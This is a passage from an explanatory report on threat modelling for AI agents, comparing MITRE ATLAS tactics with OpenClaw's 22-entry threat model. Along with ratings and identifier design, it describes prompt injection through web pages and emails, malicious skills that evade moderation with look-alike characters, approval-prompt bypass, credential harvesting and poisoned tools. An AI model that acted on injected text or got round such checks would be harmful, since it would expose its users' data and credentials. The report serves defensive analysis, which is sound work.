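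The project's choice of Execution is defensible because the approval prompt exists to control commands, and an engineer responsible for running commands safely would probably look there first. ATLAS does not keep this threat under a single tactic either. MITRE also mentions disabling user confirmations under Escape to Host (AML.T0105), a Privilege Escalation technique, for cases where this lets the attacker run tools outside the agent's isolated environment.

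### One tactic or several?

Strom and colleagues treat tactics as tags, so a technique can have one for each of its uses. ATLAS works the same way, but in its July 2026 data, excluding sub-techniques, 93 of the 101 techniques have only one tactic. Six have two tactics, and two techniques (Evade AI Model and AI Agent Tool Invocation) have three.

Some techniques belong to more than one tactic, so adding up the techniques under each tactic gives 111, ten more than ATLAS contains. The overlap is small overall but large for certain tactics. Privilege Escalation has four techniques, and only Escape to Host belongs to it alone. Lateral Movement shares two of its three techniques. If MITRE allowed each technique only one tactic, these two tactics could be left with one technique each, and a defender might wrongly conclude that attackers have few ways to gain permissions or move between systems.

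A drawback of tags is that an identifier such as AML.T0081 does not show whether the attacker changed an agent's settings to stay in the system or to avoid a safeguard. MITRE solves this in its case studies by recording one tactic alongside the technique for each step. Those pairs are better suited than identifiers alone to counting what attackers did, as opposed to what they could do.

MITRE also sometimes avoids multiple tags by creating a separate technique for each goal. An attacker who makes an agent use its tools could be using any of these:

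- AML.T0053, for execution, privilege escalation or lateral movement;
- AML.T0085.001, to collect data;
- AML.T0086, to send data out;
- AML.T0098, to find credentials;
- AML.T0101, to destroy data.

This makes it easy to find every way of stealing data but harder to find every misuse of tools, because a team that searches only for AML.T0053 will miss the other four.

OpenClaw's scheme allows only one tactic per threat because the tactic is part of the ID. Each threat is therefore counted once, and the eight groups add up to exactly 22. But a threat that fits two tactics is harder to find. For example, publishing a malicious skill, an add-on that users download from OpenClaw's marketplace, is T-PERSIST-001. The skill can stay on a user's system for a long time, which fits Persistence, but it also gives the attacker a way in. Someone reviewing all the ways into OpenClaw would not find it under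 Initial Access.

The project's mappings to ATLAS could in principle supply the missing tactic, but they often point somewhere else entirely. Comparing OpenClaw's mapping table with the July 2026 ATLAS data gives this result:

| Where the mapped ATLAS technique belongs | OpenClaw threats |
|---|---|
| The same tactic as the OpenClaw group | 8 |
| A different tactic | 11 |
| No such technique in the current data | 3 |

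OpenClaw's three Persistence threats all map to supply-chain techniques that ATLAS puts under Initial Access. T-EXEC-004 maps to Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043), which is under AI Attack Staging, a tactic OpenClaw does not use as a group. Two people sorting the same 22 threats by tactic could therefore get quite different charts if one used OpenClaw's IDs and the other used its mappings.

### When should one entry become two?

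A different goal is one reason to separate two behaviours. Strom and colleagues also compare how attackers carry them out, who uses them, what they require, how defenders detect them and what would prevent them. They ask whether defenders and red teams would naturally treat the behaviours separately. A new behaviour that works the same way as an existing one, and can be defended against in the same way, should normally go into the existing entry.

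Strom and colleagues work through two examples. In the first, process injection, an attacker loads malicious code into a program that is already running. This can hide the code or give it the program's permissions, so the technique belongs under both Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation. Many groups use it, and detecting it requires watching how running programs interact. Related methods start a new program instead, which gives defenders different opportunities to detect them. Strom and colleagues conclude that process injection should be its own technique, with its variants as sub-techniques.

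The second example, SQL injection, shows that an attack's frequency and severity don't determine whether it gets its own entry. In SQL injection, an attacker sends input to a badly written website so that its database runs the input as a command. The attack is very common and can lead to anything from theft to persistence. But Strom and colleagues include it in the existing technique Exploit Public-Facing Application because it is one way of exploiting a flaw in a public website, and its variants have similar detection methods and fixes.

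ATLAS has to make finer distinctions for text that reaches an agent. The same malicious sentence can fall under four different entries, depending on where it comes from:

| Source of the text | Entry | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| A website the attacker controls | Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078) | Initial Access |
| A public form, inbox or shared document | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) | Initial Access, Persistence |
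| A data source the agent's tools trust | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099) | Persistence |
| A malicious tool that alters its own answers | AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Runtime Response (AML.T0110.002) | Persistence |

These distinctions make sense for defence because each case allows a different response: a company can block a website, filter a public form, restrict who may edit a database or remove a tool. The distinctions fit the rule about goals less well, because an attacker could want the same thing in all four cases. MITRE notes that the second and third cases can apply together, when the attacker uses a public form to get text into a trusted source. A threat modeller who cannot tell which entry fits should first work out how the text gets in.

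Sub-techniques let MITRE record differences like these without adding more top-level techniques. Before ATT&CK introduced them in 2020, some techniques were very broad and others described a single behaviour, which made the catalogue hard to read. Each sub-technique has only one parent but does not have to share all of that parent's tactics. For example, Process Hollowing is a form of process injection that Strom and colleagues place under Defense Evasion but not Privilege Escalation. ATLAS is simpler because when a technique with several tactics has sub-techniques, they all share the parent's tactics.

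In July 2026, MITRE divided AI Agent Tool Poisoning into three sub-techniques. The attacker can tamper with the tool description that the model reads, the tool's code, or the answers the tool returns. The code of the fake Postmark email tool, for example, secretly copied outgoing emails to the attacker. The model did not need to follow any malicious instruction, so a filter for suspicious text would not have stopped the attack. The sub-techniques have separate entries because they need different defences, even though the attacker's goal is the same.

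An analyst mapping a report should use the sub-technique if the report gives enough detail and the parent technique otherwise, but not both for the same procedure. One action can still have several labels if they describe different aspects of it. Strom and colleagues give the example of an attacker who controls a computer through web traffic on an unusual network port. Using web traffic and using an unusual port are separate techniques, and defenders can detect them separately.

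### Separating Collection from Exfiltration

The same reasoning applies to splitting one tactic into two. The original Windows version of ATT&CK had no Collection tactic and treated gathering data as part of Exfiltration. According to Strom and colleagues, MITRE separated them because attackers have different motives and take different actions in each, defenders can detect them in different places, and some time may pass between them.

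OpenClaw puts collection and exfiltration back into one group, with the code EXFIL, and there is a case for doing this with agents. In AML.CS0037, researchers sent a customer-service agent a single prompt asking it to retrieve a customer file and all of the company's sales records, then email the results back. MITRE records two Collection steps and one Exfiltration step, but the researchers did not have to intervene between them. The argument from timing is much weaker when one message sets off the whole sequence.

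The argument from detection still holds, because retrieving thousands of records and emailing an unknown address are different events. OpenClaw's recommendation for T-EXFIL-001, a list of approved web addresses that the agent may contact, works only against the email.

Some attacks also stop after collection. In AML.CS0038, a researcher's email made Google's Gemini find a private document and put its contents into the user's chat. MITRE's sequence ends there, without an Exfiltration step. Under OpenClaw's scheme, this would be an EXFIL threat even though no data had left the user's account. A small project can reasonably use one group for collection and exfiltration, but each entry should then state whether the attack exfiltrates data.

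### Do people and tools assign the same labels?

Clear labelling rules do not guarantee consistent labels. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) studied products that look for attacks on individual computers. They collected 2,251 detection rules, as of October 2022, from Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic. These rules search for suspicious activity, and the companies' analysts had labelled each rule with ATT&CK techniques.

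Virkud and colleagues looked for rules that named the same malware, software flaw, hacking group or other threat. They found 37 threats that at least two of the products mentioned. For 19 of these, no two products shared a technique, and the labels matched perfectly for only one. Across all 37 threats, the products agreed on 37 of 296 labels, or 12.5%. For the nine threats that all three products mentioned, they agreed on 4 of 141 labels.

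These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement. A hacking group does many things, so two companies' rules about the same group can detect different actions and correctly label them differently. The better evidence comes from individual rules that detect the same thing.

Elastic and Splunk, for example, had nearly identical rules for detecting suspicious uses of nslookup, a Windows program that looks up internet addresses. Elastic labelled its rule Command and Control, while Splunk labelled its rule Exfiltration. Virkud and colleagues consider both labels reasonable. For the same event, an analyst using Elastic would suspect that someone was controlling the computer, while an analyst using Splunk would suspect theft. Reading the definitions more carefully would not have resolved the difference, because the choice of tactic depends on the attacker's goal, which can't be determined from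 the event.

In other cases, the techniques overlap. For a Linux flaw that gives an attacker higher permissions, Carbon Black chose Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism, while Elastic and Splunk chose Exploitation for Privilege Escalation, and both descriptions fit. Carbon Black also labeled its own rules inconsistently. It had two rules for the NotPetya malware, and every event that triggered the narrower rule would also trigger the broader one, but only the broader rule had a Credential Access label.

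A MITRE staff member told the researchers that this variety might be a good thing. Virkud and colleagues agree that it is unlikely to cause problems for experienced analysts who use the labels to explain an alert. It is a more serious problem for anyone who adds up labels from different products and assumes they mean the same thing.

People agree more when they label the same text under shared instructions. Two studies measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026), annotators labelled reports of real intrusions in six rounds of cross-checking and reached 0.68 across 114 techniques. For *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two cybersecurity researchers checked 147 existing labels from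 25 reports and reached 0.67 on a version of the score that gives small disagreements less weight.

Researchers conventionally call such scores "substantial" agreement. But the second study's task was relatively easy, because the two researchers only had to judge whether a proposed label fitted the official definition, not choose one from hundreds. They still disagreed fairly often, which suggests that some of the difficulty comes from the categories or the reports, and not only from careless labelling.

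Language models still make mistakes when they classify attacks. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) tested how well three models could identify the ATT&CK techniques supported by evidence in 45 reports on what malware did in an isolated test environment. They scored 0.71 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed labels and false ones. They found techniques that a set of fixed detection rules could not, and made far fewer false claims than the rules did.

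However, all three models missed masquerading, in which an attacker makes something malicious look legitimate, in all 21 reports where it was a correct label. For ten techniques, every model both missed real examples and applied the label where the technique was absent. The researchers attributed the errors to difficulty judging whether a particular report contained enough evidence, rather than to a lack of knowledge about the techniques.

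A threat can be labelled with the wrong technique but still be placed under the right tactic. Haque and colleagues, cited in the study of open-source models, found that in a third of their errors, language models chose a neighbouring technique under the same tactic. Grouping by tactic hides those errors, so a chart of tactics can be more accurate than the technique labels it is based on.

Automatic mappings between catalogues don't easily replace human judgement either. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026) describes a system that predicts which techniques apply to a known software flaw. Its developers compared labels chosen by experts with labels derived by following links from one public catalogue to the next. They then trained the system only on the experts' labels and kept the derived ones as a separate, weaker source of evidence.

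All of these studies concern ATT&CK, which has had more than a decade to refine its definitions. There is little reason to expect better agreement on ATLAS, where the same sentence can fall under a different technique and tactic depending on its source. For a project threat model, it is sensible to have two people choose the tactic separately and then discuss any differences, as the two researchers did with the 25 reports. If they disagree because they imagined different goals for the attacker, the entry may need to be split into two threats.

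## How is such a threat model built for one AI system?

Developers choose a tactic for each threat fairly late in building a project threat model. They first have to decide which parts of the system to cover, then identify where it meets people or data it should not trust and how information moves between its parts. OpenClaw's maintainers have published the results of all these steps, along with ratings, attack chains and recommendations. In late November 2026, the online version listed 22 threats, and OpenClaw still labelled it "1.0-draft".

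### Scope

OpenClaw's maintainers put six components in scope:

- the agent runtime, which runs the model's sessions and tool calls;
- the gateway, which checks who is connecting and passes messages to the right agent;
- the integrations with WhatsApp, Telegram and other messaging services;
- ClawHub, the marketplace where people publish skills;
- MCP servers, external programs that give the agent extra tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol;
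- user devices, but only in part.

A scope like this can serve as a checklist, since every component should appear in at least one threat. Each of the 22 entries lists the components it affects, and none lists MCP servers. Some general entries do apply, such as T-EXEC-003, which concerns all tool calls, but it describes an attacker who manipulates the values passed to a legitimate tool. The only malicious tools with an entry are skills from ClawHub, so the fake Postmark email tool would have no obvious place in the model.

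### Trust boundaries and data flows

A trust boundary is a point where something passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one, so the system should check or restrict it there. OpenClaw's threat model has five trust boundaries. Its threat entries do not record which boundary each attack crosses, so the last column below matches threats to boundaries by the components the threats affect.

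| Boundary | What OpenClaw does there | A threat at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Channel access | Checks senders against an approved list, and devices by pairing code, token or password | Someone imitates an approved sender (T-ACCESS-002) |
| 2. Session isolation | Keeps conversations apart and limits the tools each agent can use | Someone gets the agent to reveal data from a conversation (T-DISC-002) |
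| 3. Tool execution | Runs commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment, or on the host computer with an approval check | Someone disguises a command to get past the check (T-EXEC-004) |
| 4. External content | Wraps web pages, emails and webhooks in markers and adds a warning | A web page contains instructions for the model (T-EXEC-002) |
| 5. Supply chain | Requires skill publishers to have a GitHub account at least 14 days old, and scans their skills | Someone publishes a malicious skill (T-PERSIST-001) |

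A data flow is a route by which information moves through the system. OpenClaw's maintainers list six:

| Flow | Route | Data | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Messaging service to gateway | User messages | Encryption and the list of approved senders |
| F2 | Gateway to agent | Routed messages | Session isolation |
| F3 | Agent to tools | Tool calls | Tool policies |
| F4 | Agent to external websites | Requests for pages | Blocking of internal network addresses |
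| F5 | ClawHub to agent | Skill code | Moderation and scanning |
| F6 | Agent to messaging service | Replies | Output filtering |

To find threats, a developer can ask what an attacker could forge, alter, read or overload in each flow. On F1, for example, an attacker could forge the sender's identity (T-ACCESS-002), write instructions into a message (T-EXEC-001) or send enough messages to use up the user's API credits (T-IMPACT-002).

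This method works only for the listed flows. F4 covers the agent's requests to websites but not the pages that come back, and no flow covers incoming emails or webhooks. Indirect prompt injection (T-EXEC-002) arrives by these routes, so a developer who used only the six flows could miss it. Boundary 4 does cover incoming content, which is a good reason to use the list of boundaries as well as the list of flows.

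The protections also need checking against the threats. The flow table lists "output filtering" for F6, but OpenClaw's *Impact (AML.TA0011)* recommends adding an output filter to defend against T-IMPACT-003, in which an attacker makes the agent send offensive messages. The only existing defence in that entry is the model provider's content policy. The flow table may be referring to the provider's filtering, but a reader could easily conclude that OpenClaw has its own filter.

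Session isolation is weaker than it looks in the list of boundaries. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the label that identifies a session only routes messages and does not authorise anyone to read them. By default, an agent that has tools and runs outside the sandbox can read and search every agent's sessions on the same gateway, including other users' transcripts.

OpenClaw accepts this because it supports only one person, or one group whose members trust each other, on each gateway. People who do not trust each other should run separate gateways. But under *Discovery (AML.TA0008)*, OpenClaw's threat model lists session isolation as the existing defence against T-DISC-002 and rates the remaining risk as medium because data within a session is accessible. In the default setup, an attacker who could manipulate an unsandboxed agent might also reach data from other sessions.

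### Twenty-two threats under eight codes

The maintainers then group the threats by ATLAS tactic. Their risk matrix, which rates threats by likelihood and impact, includes only 13 of the 22.

| Code | ATLAS tactic | Threats | In the risk matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECON | Reconnaissance | 2 | 0 |
| ACCESS | Initial Access | 3 | 3 |
| EXEC | Execution | 4 | 3 |
| PERSIST | Persistence | 3 | 2 |
| EVADE | Defense Evasion | 2 | 1 |
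| DISC | Discovery | 2 | 0 |
| EXFIL | Collection and Exfiltration | 3 | 2 |
| IMPACT | Impact | 3 | 2 |

The eight codes cover nine of ATLAS's sixteen tactics, because EXFIL combines two. The seven tactics without a code are Resource Development, AI Model Access, Privilege Escalation, Credential Access, Lateral Movement, AI Attack Staging, and Command and Control.

A threat model can leave out a tactic and still include the attack, as OpenClaw's does by listing credential theft under other codes. The missing Command and Control tactic is a more serious gap. In HiddenLayer's attack, a compromised agent fetched new tasks from the researchers' server, and none of the 22 entries describes this.

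Leaving a threat out of the matrix can matter too. Most of the nine missing threats have a low or medium residual risk, meaning the risk left after existing defences. The exception is T-EXEC-003, which OpenClaw rates as high because the defence relies on a user's judgement. This threat has no likelihood, impact or priority rating, and the model's summary of recommendations doesn't mention it.

The count of 22 threats applies only to the model in OpenClaw's documentation. OpenClaw (2026) keeps another version in a separate file, which supplies its trust website. ai-hpc's *Lecture 41*, part of a course on AI agents, reports that the website's list had 37 threats: 6 critical, 16 high, 12 medium and 3 low.

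### Following one attack chain

The documentation lists seven attributes for each threat: an ATLAS technique, a description, an attack vector (the means of attack), the affected components, the current mitigations, the residual risk and recommendations. The three threats below form an attack chain that OpenClaw calls "Skill-based data theft". Their full entries are under OpenClaw's *Persistence (AML.TA0006)*, *Defense evasion (AML.TA0007)* and *Collection and exfiltration (AML.TA0009, AML.TA0010)*. The last three rows come from the risk matrix and the summary of recommendations.

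| | T-PERSIST-001 | T-EVADE-001 | T-EXFIL-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Malicious skill installation | Moderation pattern bypass | Credential harvesting |
| ATLAS technique | AML.T0010.001 | AML.T0043 | AML.T0009 |
| Description | The attacker publishes a malicious skill on ClawHub | The attacker writes the skill so that it passes ClawHub's checks | The skill collects credentials from the agent |
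| Attack vector | A new account and hidden code | Look-alike characters, encoding tricks, code that loads later | Code that reads environment variables and configuration files |
| Affected components | ClawHub, skill loading, agent execution | ClawHub's moderation and scanning | The environment in which skills run |
| Current mitigations | Minimum account age, code scanning, review by a language model, VirusTotal | The same scanning and review | Scanning for suspicious handling of credentials |
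| Residual risk | High | Medium | Critical |
| Recommendations | A sandbox for skills, more community review | More detection patterns | A sandbox for skills, isolated credentials |
| Likelihood and impact | High, critical | High, medium | Medium, critical |
| Risk level and priority | Critical, P0 | Medium, P2 | Critical, P0 |
| Item in the summary | R-002 | None | R-002 |

VirusTotal is a service that scans files for malicious code. P0 is the most urgent priority and P2 the least. The chain is realistic because one of MITRE's four OpenClaw cases was a demonstration with a poisoned skill.

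The IDs connect these parts of the model. For example, recommendation R-002, which is to run skills in a sandbox, addresses T-PERSIST-001 and T-EXFIL-003. A reader can look up both threats in the matrix to see how urgent the work is, in the chain to see how they are related, and in the full entries to see which components to change.

This attack works only if every step succeeds, so the defenders can stop it by blocking any one step, though blocking some steps helps them more than blocking others.

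Suppose defenders break the first link by keeping attackers from opening new publisher accounts. An attacker could still take over the account of someone who already publishes a popular skill. This separate threat, T-PERSIST-002, leads to the same theft of credentials. The minimum account age would not help, because the stolen account may be years old.

Better scanning would break the second link, T-EVADE-001, for both new and hijacked skills. But the scanners would have to recognise each new disguise. The language-model review and VirusTotal also run only if the service's operator has set up access to them.

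Isolating credentials would break the third link, T-EXFIL-003, no matter how the skill reached the agent. The malicious skill could still do other damage, so T-PERSIST-001 would remain a threat. A sandbox could limit both T-EXFIL-003 and the other damage, depending on what it allowed a skill to do. That makes R-002 a sensible top priority, and the IDs make the reason easy to see.

The chain leaves out two steps where the theft could also be stopped. A user has to install the skill, and the skill has to send the credentials to the attacker. Defenses could include, for example, warning users about new publishers or restricting a skill's network access. The maintainers recommend a list of approved web addresses (R-007), but it would probably not be enough to restrict that access, because it applies to the agent's page-fetching tool and a skill's code could make its own connections.

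Some links also depend on how the user has configured OpenClaw. In the chain from prompt injection to command execution, the middle link is approval bypass (T-EXEC-004). But according to OpenClaw, the default for a single trusted operator allows commands to run on the host computer without an approval prompt. In that setup, the attacker has no approval check to bypass, so improving the check would not break the chain.

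These cross-references make the model more work to extend. *Add credential, supply chain, and TOCTOU threat entries from security audit*, by the contributor thebenignhacker, proposed eight new threats, apparently for the website's longer list. It also included ratings for all eight, three new attack chains, a new recommendation, a change to an existing recommendation, and updates to the ATLAS mappings. The proposal was still open in April 2026.

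### Do the ratings agree with one another?

Sorting the 13 rated threats by likelihood and impact shows where the maintainers gave the same combination different risk levels:

| Likelihood | Impact | Rated critical | Rated high | Rated medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Critical | T-EXEC-001, T-PERSIST-001 | | |
| Medium | Critical | T-EXFIL-003 | T-IMPACT-001 | |
| High | High | | T-EXEC-002 | |
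| Medium | High | | T-EXEC-004, T-ACCESS-003, T-EXFIL-001 | |
| High | Medium | | T-IMPACT-002 | T-EVADE-001 |
| Low | High | | | T-ACCESS-001, T-ACCESS-002, T-PERSIST-002 |

Credential harvesting (T-EXFIL-003) and unauthorised command execution (T-IMPACT-001) both have medium likelihood and critical impact, but OpenClaw rates the first a critical risk and the second a high risk. Under OpenClaw's guide for contributors, medium likelihood with critical impact makes a high risk, so the rating for T-EXFIL-003 is too high.

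The guide also allows a critical rating for "full system compromise", whatever the likelihood. This could justify the critical rating for credential harvesting (T-EXFIL-003), since stolen credentials can give an attacker extensive access. But it applies at least as well to T-IMPACT-001, in which the attacker can run any command on the user's computer. The maintainers could defend rating both threats critical or both high, but it is hard to see why credential harvesting should be rated higher.

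The other pair is resource exhaustion (T-IMPACT-002) and getting a skill past moderation (T-EVADE-001). Both have high likelihood and medium impact, and the guide has no rule for that combination. It specifies a result for only 7 of the 13 threats in the matrix. The ratings for the other six depend on how a maintainer interprets phrases such as "significant damage likely" and "moderate risk".

Existing defences may not explain the difference. OpenClaw has several against malicious skills and none against resource exhaustion, but in February 2026 its *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026) gave both threats a high residual risk and described the moderation patterns as easily bypassed.

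A more likely cause is that the maintainers have no stated rule on whether a threat's impact includes what it makes possible later. Publishing a malicious skill does no damage until someone installs it, yet the impact of T-PERSIST-001 is rated critical, presumably because of what follows. T-EVADE-001 leads to the same credential theft, but its impact is rated medium. Counting later consequences for every threat would raise the rating of T-EVADE-001, while counting only immediate harm would lower that of T-PERSIST-001.

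The likelihood ratings are more consistent. An attacker can complete a later step in a chain only if the earlier ones have succeeded, so the later step should not be rated more likely than they are. All three of OpenClaw's chains follow this rule. In the skill chain, for example, publishing the skill and evading moderation are rated high, while harvesting credentials is rated medium.

The matrix can also be compared with the residual risks in the full entries. They match for 8 of the 13 threats. Three differ:

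| Threat | Risk level in the matrix | Residual risk in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| T-PERSIST-001 | Critical | High |
| T-IMPACT-001 | High | Critical |
| T-PERSIST-002 | Medium | High |

The maintainers do not state whether the ratings in the matrix apply before or after the existing defences. If they apply before, the figures for T-PERSIST-001 make sense, because the defences have reduced the risk. But then T-IMPACT-001 and T-PERSIST-002 would have become more dangerous because of their defences. If the ratings apply after the defences, all three pairs should match.

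For the remaining two threats, direct and indirect prompt injection, OpenClaw now describes the residual risk as "model-tier dependent", which is not one of its four levels. The entry for direct injection cites a public contest in 2026 in which attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the same entry, attackers who adapt to a defence succeed more than 80% of the time, even against the best defences. A single level would hide that range, but without one, readers cannot rank these two threats against the others by residual risk.

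Some of the mismatches arose because the maintainers updated the entries but not the matrix, whose 13 rows are all the same as in February. At that time, ClawHub's automatic checks covered a skill's name, description and file paths but not its code. They now cover the code too, and the maintainers have added language-model review and VirusTotal. In the entries, the residual risk has fallen from critical to high for T-PERSIST-001 and from high to medium for T-EVADE-001, and the two prompt injection entries no longer have fixed levels. The maintainers may have reviewed the matrix and found nothing to change, but its high likelihood of evading moderation is hard to reconcile with checks that have improved so much.

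The recommendations show a smaller effect of the same kind. The February version included R-001, a recommendation to finish connecting VirusTotal, which addressed T-PERSIST-001 and T-EVADE-001. The maintainers removed it after doing the work and didn't renumber the others, so the list now begins at R-002. The removal also left no item in the summary that cites T-EVADE-001, although that threat's full entry still recommends adding detection patterns.

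Anyone can find these discrepancies by searching for an ID and comparing the results. Without IDs, a reader would have to guess whether "credential harvesting" in one table and "token theft" in another were the same threat. IDs make the judgements traceable, but to make them consistent, the maintainers would also need a rule for every combination of likelihood and impact, and a written reason for each exception.

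### Why a listed threat may not be a vulnerability

In the February version, the maintainers wrote that "nothing is explicitly out of scope". In the current version, they refer readers to OpenClaw's security policy for a list of vulnerability reports that are out of scope. These include reports that someone has exposed a gateway to the public internet, that people who do not trust each other share a gateway, or that a prompt injection worked without bypassing any other safeguard.

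Some of these are also threats in the model. OpenClaw lists the search for exposed gateways as T-RECON-001, under *Reconnaissance (AML.TA0002)*. Direct prompt injection, T-EXEC-001, is in the first row of the risk matrix and is rated critical. But if a report shows only prompt injection, the maintainers close it without taking action.

The two positions are compatible because a threat can be something the design allows, whereas under OpenClaw's policy a vulnerability is a failure of a control the project promises will hold. OpenClaw tells users to decide first who can talk to the agent and then where it can act. It also tells them to "assume the model can be manipulated", so a report that a message fooled the model only confirms that assumption.

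The same reasoning applies to actions OpenClaw permits on purpose. A copy of the policy in Docs.rs' *moe-reference 1.3.5* gives the example of an approved user exporting a session to a file elsewhere on the host computer. The maintainers do not treat this as an attacker gaining higher permissions, because they trust approved users to act on the host.

By contrast, the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) describes a high-severity flaw that did qualify. The agent could make lasting changes to the gateway's configuration that only the operator should have been able to make. Only the owner could use the affected function, but OpenClaw does not trust the model even when the model acts for the owner. After the fix, the agent can change only a narrow set of settings.

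That case also casts doubt on the medium residual risk rating for T-PERSIST-003, tampering with the agent's configuration. The rating is based on the attacker needing local access, but an attacker who could manipulate the model would not have needed it. HiddenLayer's researchers planted their lasting instructions through a web page.

The policy spares the project many reports of tricked models, but an agent can do serious harm without crossing any boundary. In the poisoned-page chain (T-EXEC-002 to T-EXFIL-001), the attacker may not have to bypass anything, because OpenClaw allows requests to arbitrary outside addresses. On a plain reading of the policy, the maintainers could close a working demonstration of this attack as prompt injection alone, although they rate both threats as high risks. A researcher who wanted them to address it could instead suggest a mitigation for the threat model,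 since OpenClaw handles such suggestions separately from vulnerability reports.

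## What should a threat identifier contain?

A threat identifier should keep referring to the same threat even if the maintainers later rename it, rate it differently or move it to another group. OpenClaw's scheme makes this difficult because each ID includes a tactic. Bypassing an approval prompt, for example, is T-EXEC-004, although it arguably fits better under Defense Evasion than Execution. ATLAS's ID for prompt injection, AML.T0051, includes no tactic, so MITRE could move the technique and keep the ID. The drawback is that readers can't tell from the ID alone what kind of attack it refers to.

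### What people use identifiers for

An identifier's most basic use is to refer to one thing that has several names. MITRE's FiGHT, a catalogue of attacks on 5G networks, contains a technique called Network Service Scanning, while ATT&CK has one called Network Service Discovery. According to CIRCL's *gsma motif*, a data file on attacks against mobile networks, they are the same technique, and the names differ only because someone renamed the FiGHT entry by mistake. Their identifiers, FGT1046 and T1046, still share the number 1046.

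Identifiers also make text easier to search. A program can find the ATT&CK techniques in a long report by looking for a T followed by four digits, whereas a search for "discovery" would return much unrelated text. *Identifiers for the 21st century* (McMurry, Juty and colleagues, 2017) recommends defining such a pattern formally and sticking to it. This advice comes from experience with biological databases, where badly chosen patterns have caused damage. Spreadsheets can read "may-15" as a date and "5e1234" as a number with an exponent, and similar problems with gene names have affected 19% of life science papers.

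Organisations that use the same identifiers can combine their data. *Information about attack techniques* explains that VirusTotal uses ATT&CK's IDs, such as T1110.001, as its own. A company can therefore match VirusTotal's results to its own detection rules without comparing names.

Finally, people need identifiers to interpret old records. Cimino, in *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century*, gives the example of "non-A-non-B hepatitis", a diagnosis that doctors once used. Renaming the entry "hepatitis C" would be wrong, because a patient who received the old diagnosis in 1980 may not have had hepatitis C. The entry has to keep its meaning even after doctors stop using it for new patients.

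A security team reading an old incident report needs to know whether the definition of a technique it cites has since changed. In October 2018, MITRE gave every ATT&CK entry a version number separate from its ID. A change to a technique's name or scope raises the major version, while a new example raises the minor one. The ID stays the same, but a reader can see from the version number that the definition has changed.

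### The argument for opaque identifiers

An identifier is meaningful if people can tell something about the entry from it, such as its category, and opaque if they can't. Cimino described an "irresistible temptation" to build a vocabulary's hierarchy into its codes, so that 1000 is the parent of 1200, which is the parent of 1280. People who know the system can then tell from a code where an entry belongs, and a search for everything beginning with 1 finds 1000 and all its descendants.

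Cimino nevertheless recommended opaque codes, for three reasons. A hierarchical scheme can run out of room, since a single decimal digit allows only ten entries at each level. Reclassifying an entry breaks the scheme. And some entries belong in two places. Hepatorenal syndrome, for example, is kidney failure in people with severe liver disease, so it belongs under both liver disease and kidney disease, but a hierarchical code can put it under only one.

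OpenClaw's threat model is unlikely to run out of numbers, since it has three digits for each tactic and no more than four threats in any of them. The other two problems do apply. A malicious skill both gets an attacker into OpenClaw and keeps them there, but its identifier, T-PERSIST-001, indicates only persistence.

Cimino's 1998 advice is still influential. *Medical Vocabularies*, SNOMED International's 2026 training guide for the clinical vocabulary SNOMED CT, uses Cimino's requirements as its headings and explains how SNOMED CT meets each one.

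McMurry and colleagues also favour opaque identifiers, but they allow an identifier to include meaning that is indisputable, unchangeable and useful to the people or programs that use the data. The type of thing identified can meet all three conditions. For example, identifiers in the genome database Ensembl that begin with ENSMUSG are for mouse genes, and a mouse gene does not become another type of thing.

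By this test, the "T" in T-EXEC-004 is fine. It distinguishes threats from recommendations such as R-006, and a threat does not become a recommendation. "EXEC" is useful, but people can reasonably dispute it, and the maintainers could change their minds.

### What reclassifying T-EXEC-004 would involve

OpenClaw cites T-EXEC-004 in five places on the main page of its threat model. Suppose the maintainers decided to move it to Defense Evasion, where the next free ID is T-EVADE-003. They would have to make these changes:

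| Place on the page | If they rename it T-EVADE-003 | If it had an opaque ID, such as T-0012 |
|---|---|---|
| Table of threats by tactic | Remove the old ID from one row and add the new ID to another | Move the ID to another row |
| Risk matrix | Change the ID | Nothing |
| Attack chain from prompt injection to command execution | Change the ID | Nothing |
| Recommendation R-006 | Change the ID | Nothing |
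| Mapping to ATLAS | Change the ID | Nothing |
| **Citations to change** | **5** | **1** |

With either kind of ID, the maintainers would also have to move the full entry from the Execution page to the Defense Evasion page.

Changing five citations would take only a few minutes. The bigger problem is the citations that OpenClaw's maintainers can't edit, such as those in other people's bug reports, articles and saved links. When the maintainers split the threat model into several pages, they kept every old link to a heading working. Such a link can contain both a threat's ID and its title, as the old link to T-EXEC-002 does. They could redirect an old link for T-EXEC-004 in the same way, but the reader would arrive at an entry with a different ID and might think the link was wrong.

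Renaming would also leave the Execution group with threats 001 to 003, so a maintainer might naturally number the next one 004. Anyone following an old reference to the approval bypass could then find an unrelated threat. To prevent this, maintainers would have to remember to skip 004.

They could also move the threat and keep its ID. They would have to change only one citation, as with an opaque ID, but a threat labelled EXEC would then appear under Defense Evasion. New readers would probably think this was a mistake.

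MITRE made a similar change on a much larger scale in 2018. Until then, techniques for attacks on phones had their own prefix, as in MOB-T1057, which still appears in the data file *mitre mobile attack attack pattern*. MITRE converted these IDs to the format it used for corporate networks, a T followed by four digits. It did the same for PRE-ATT&CK, a separate catalogue of attackers' preparations. It redirected links that contained the old IDs, but users had to update for themselves any files they had saved for the ATT&CK Navigator, a tool for marking techniques on the matrix.

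### The case for readable identifiers

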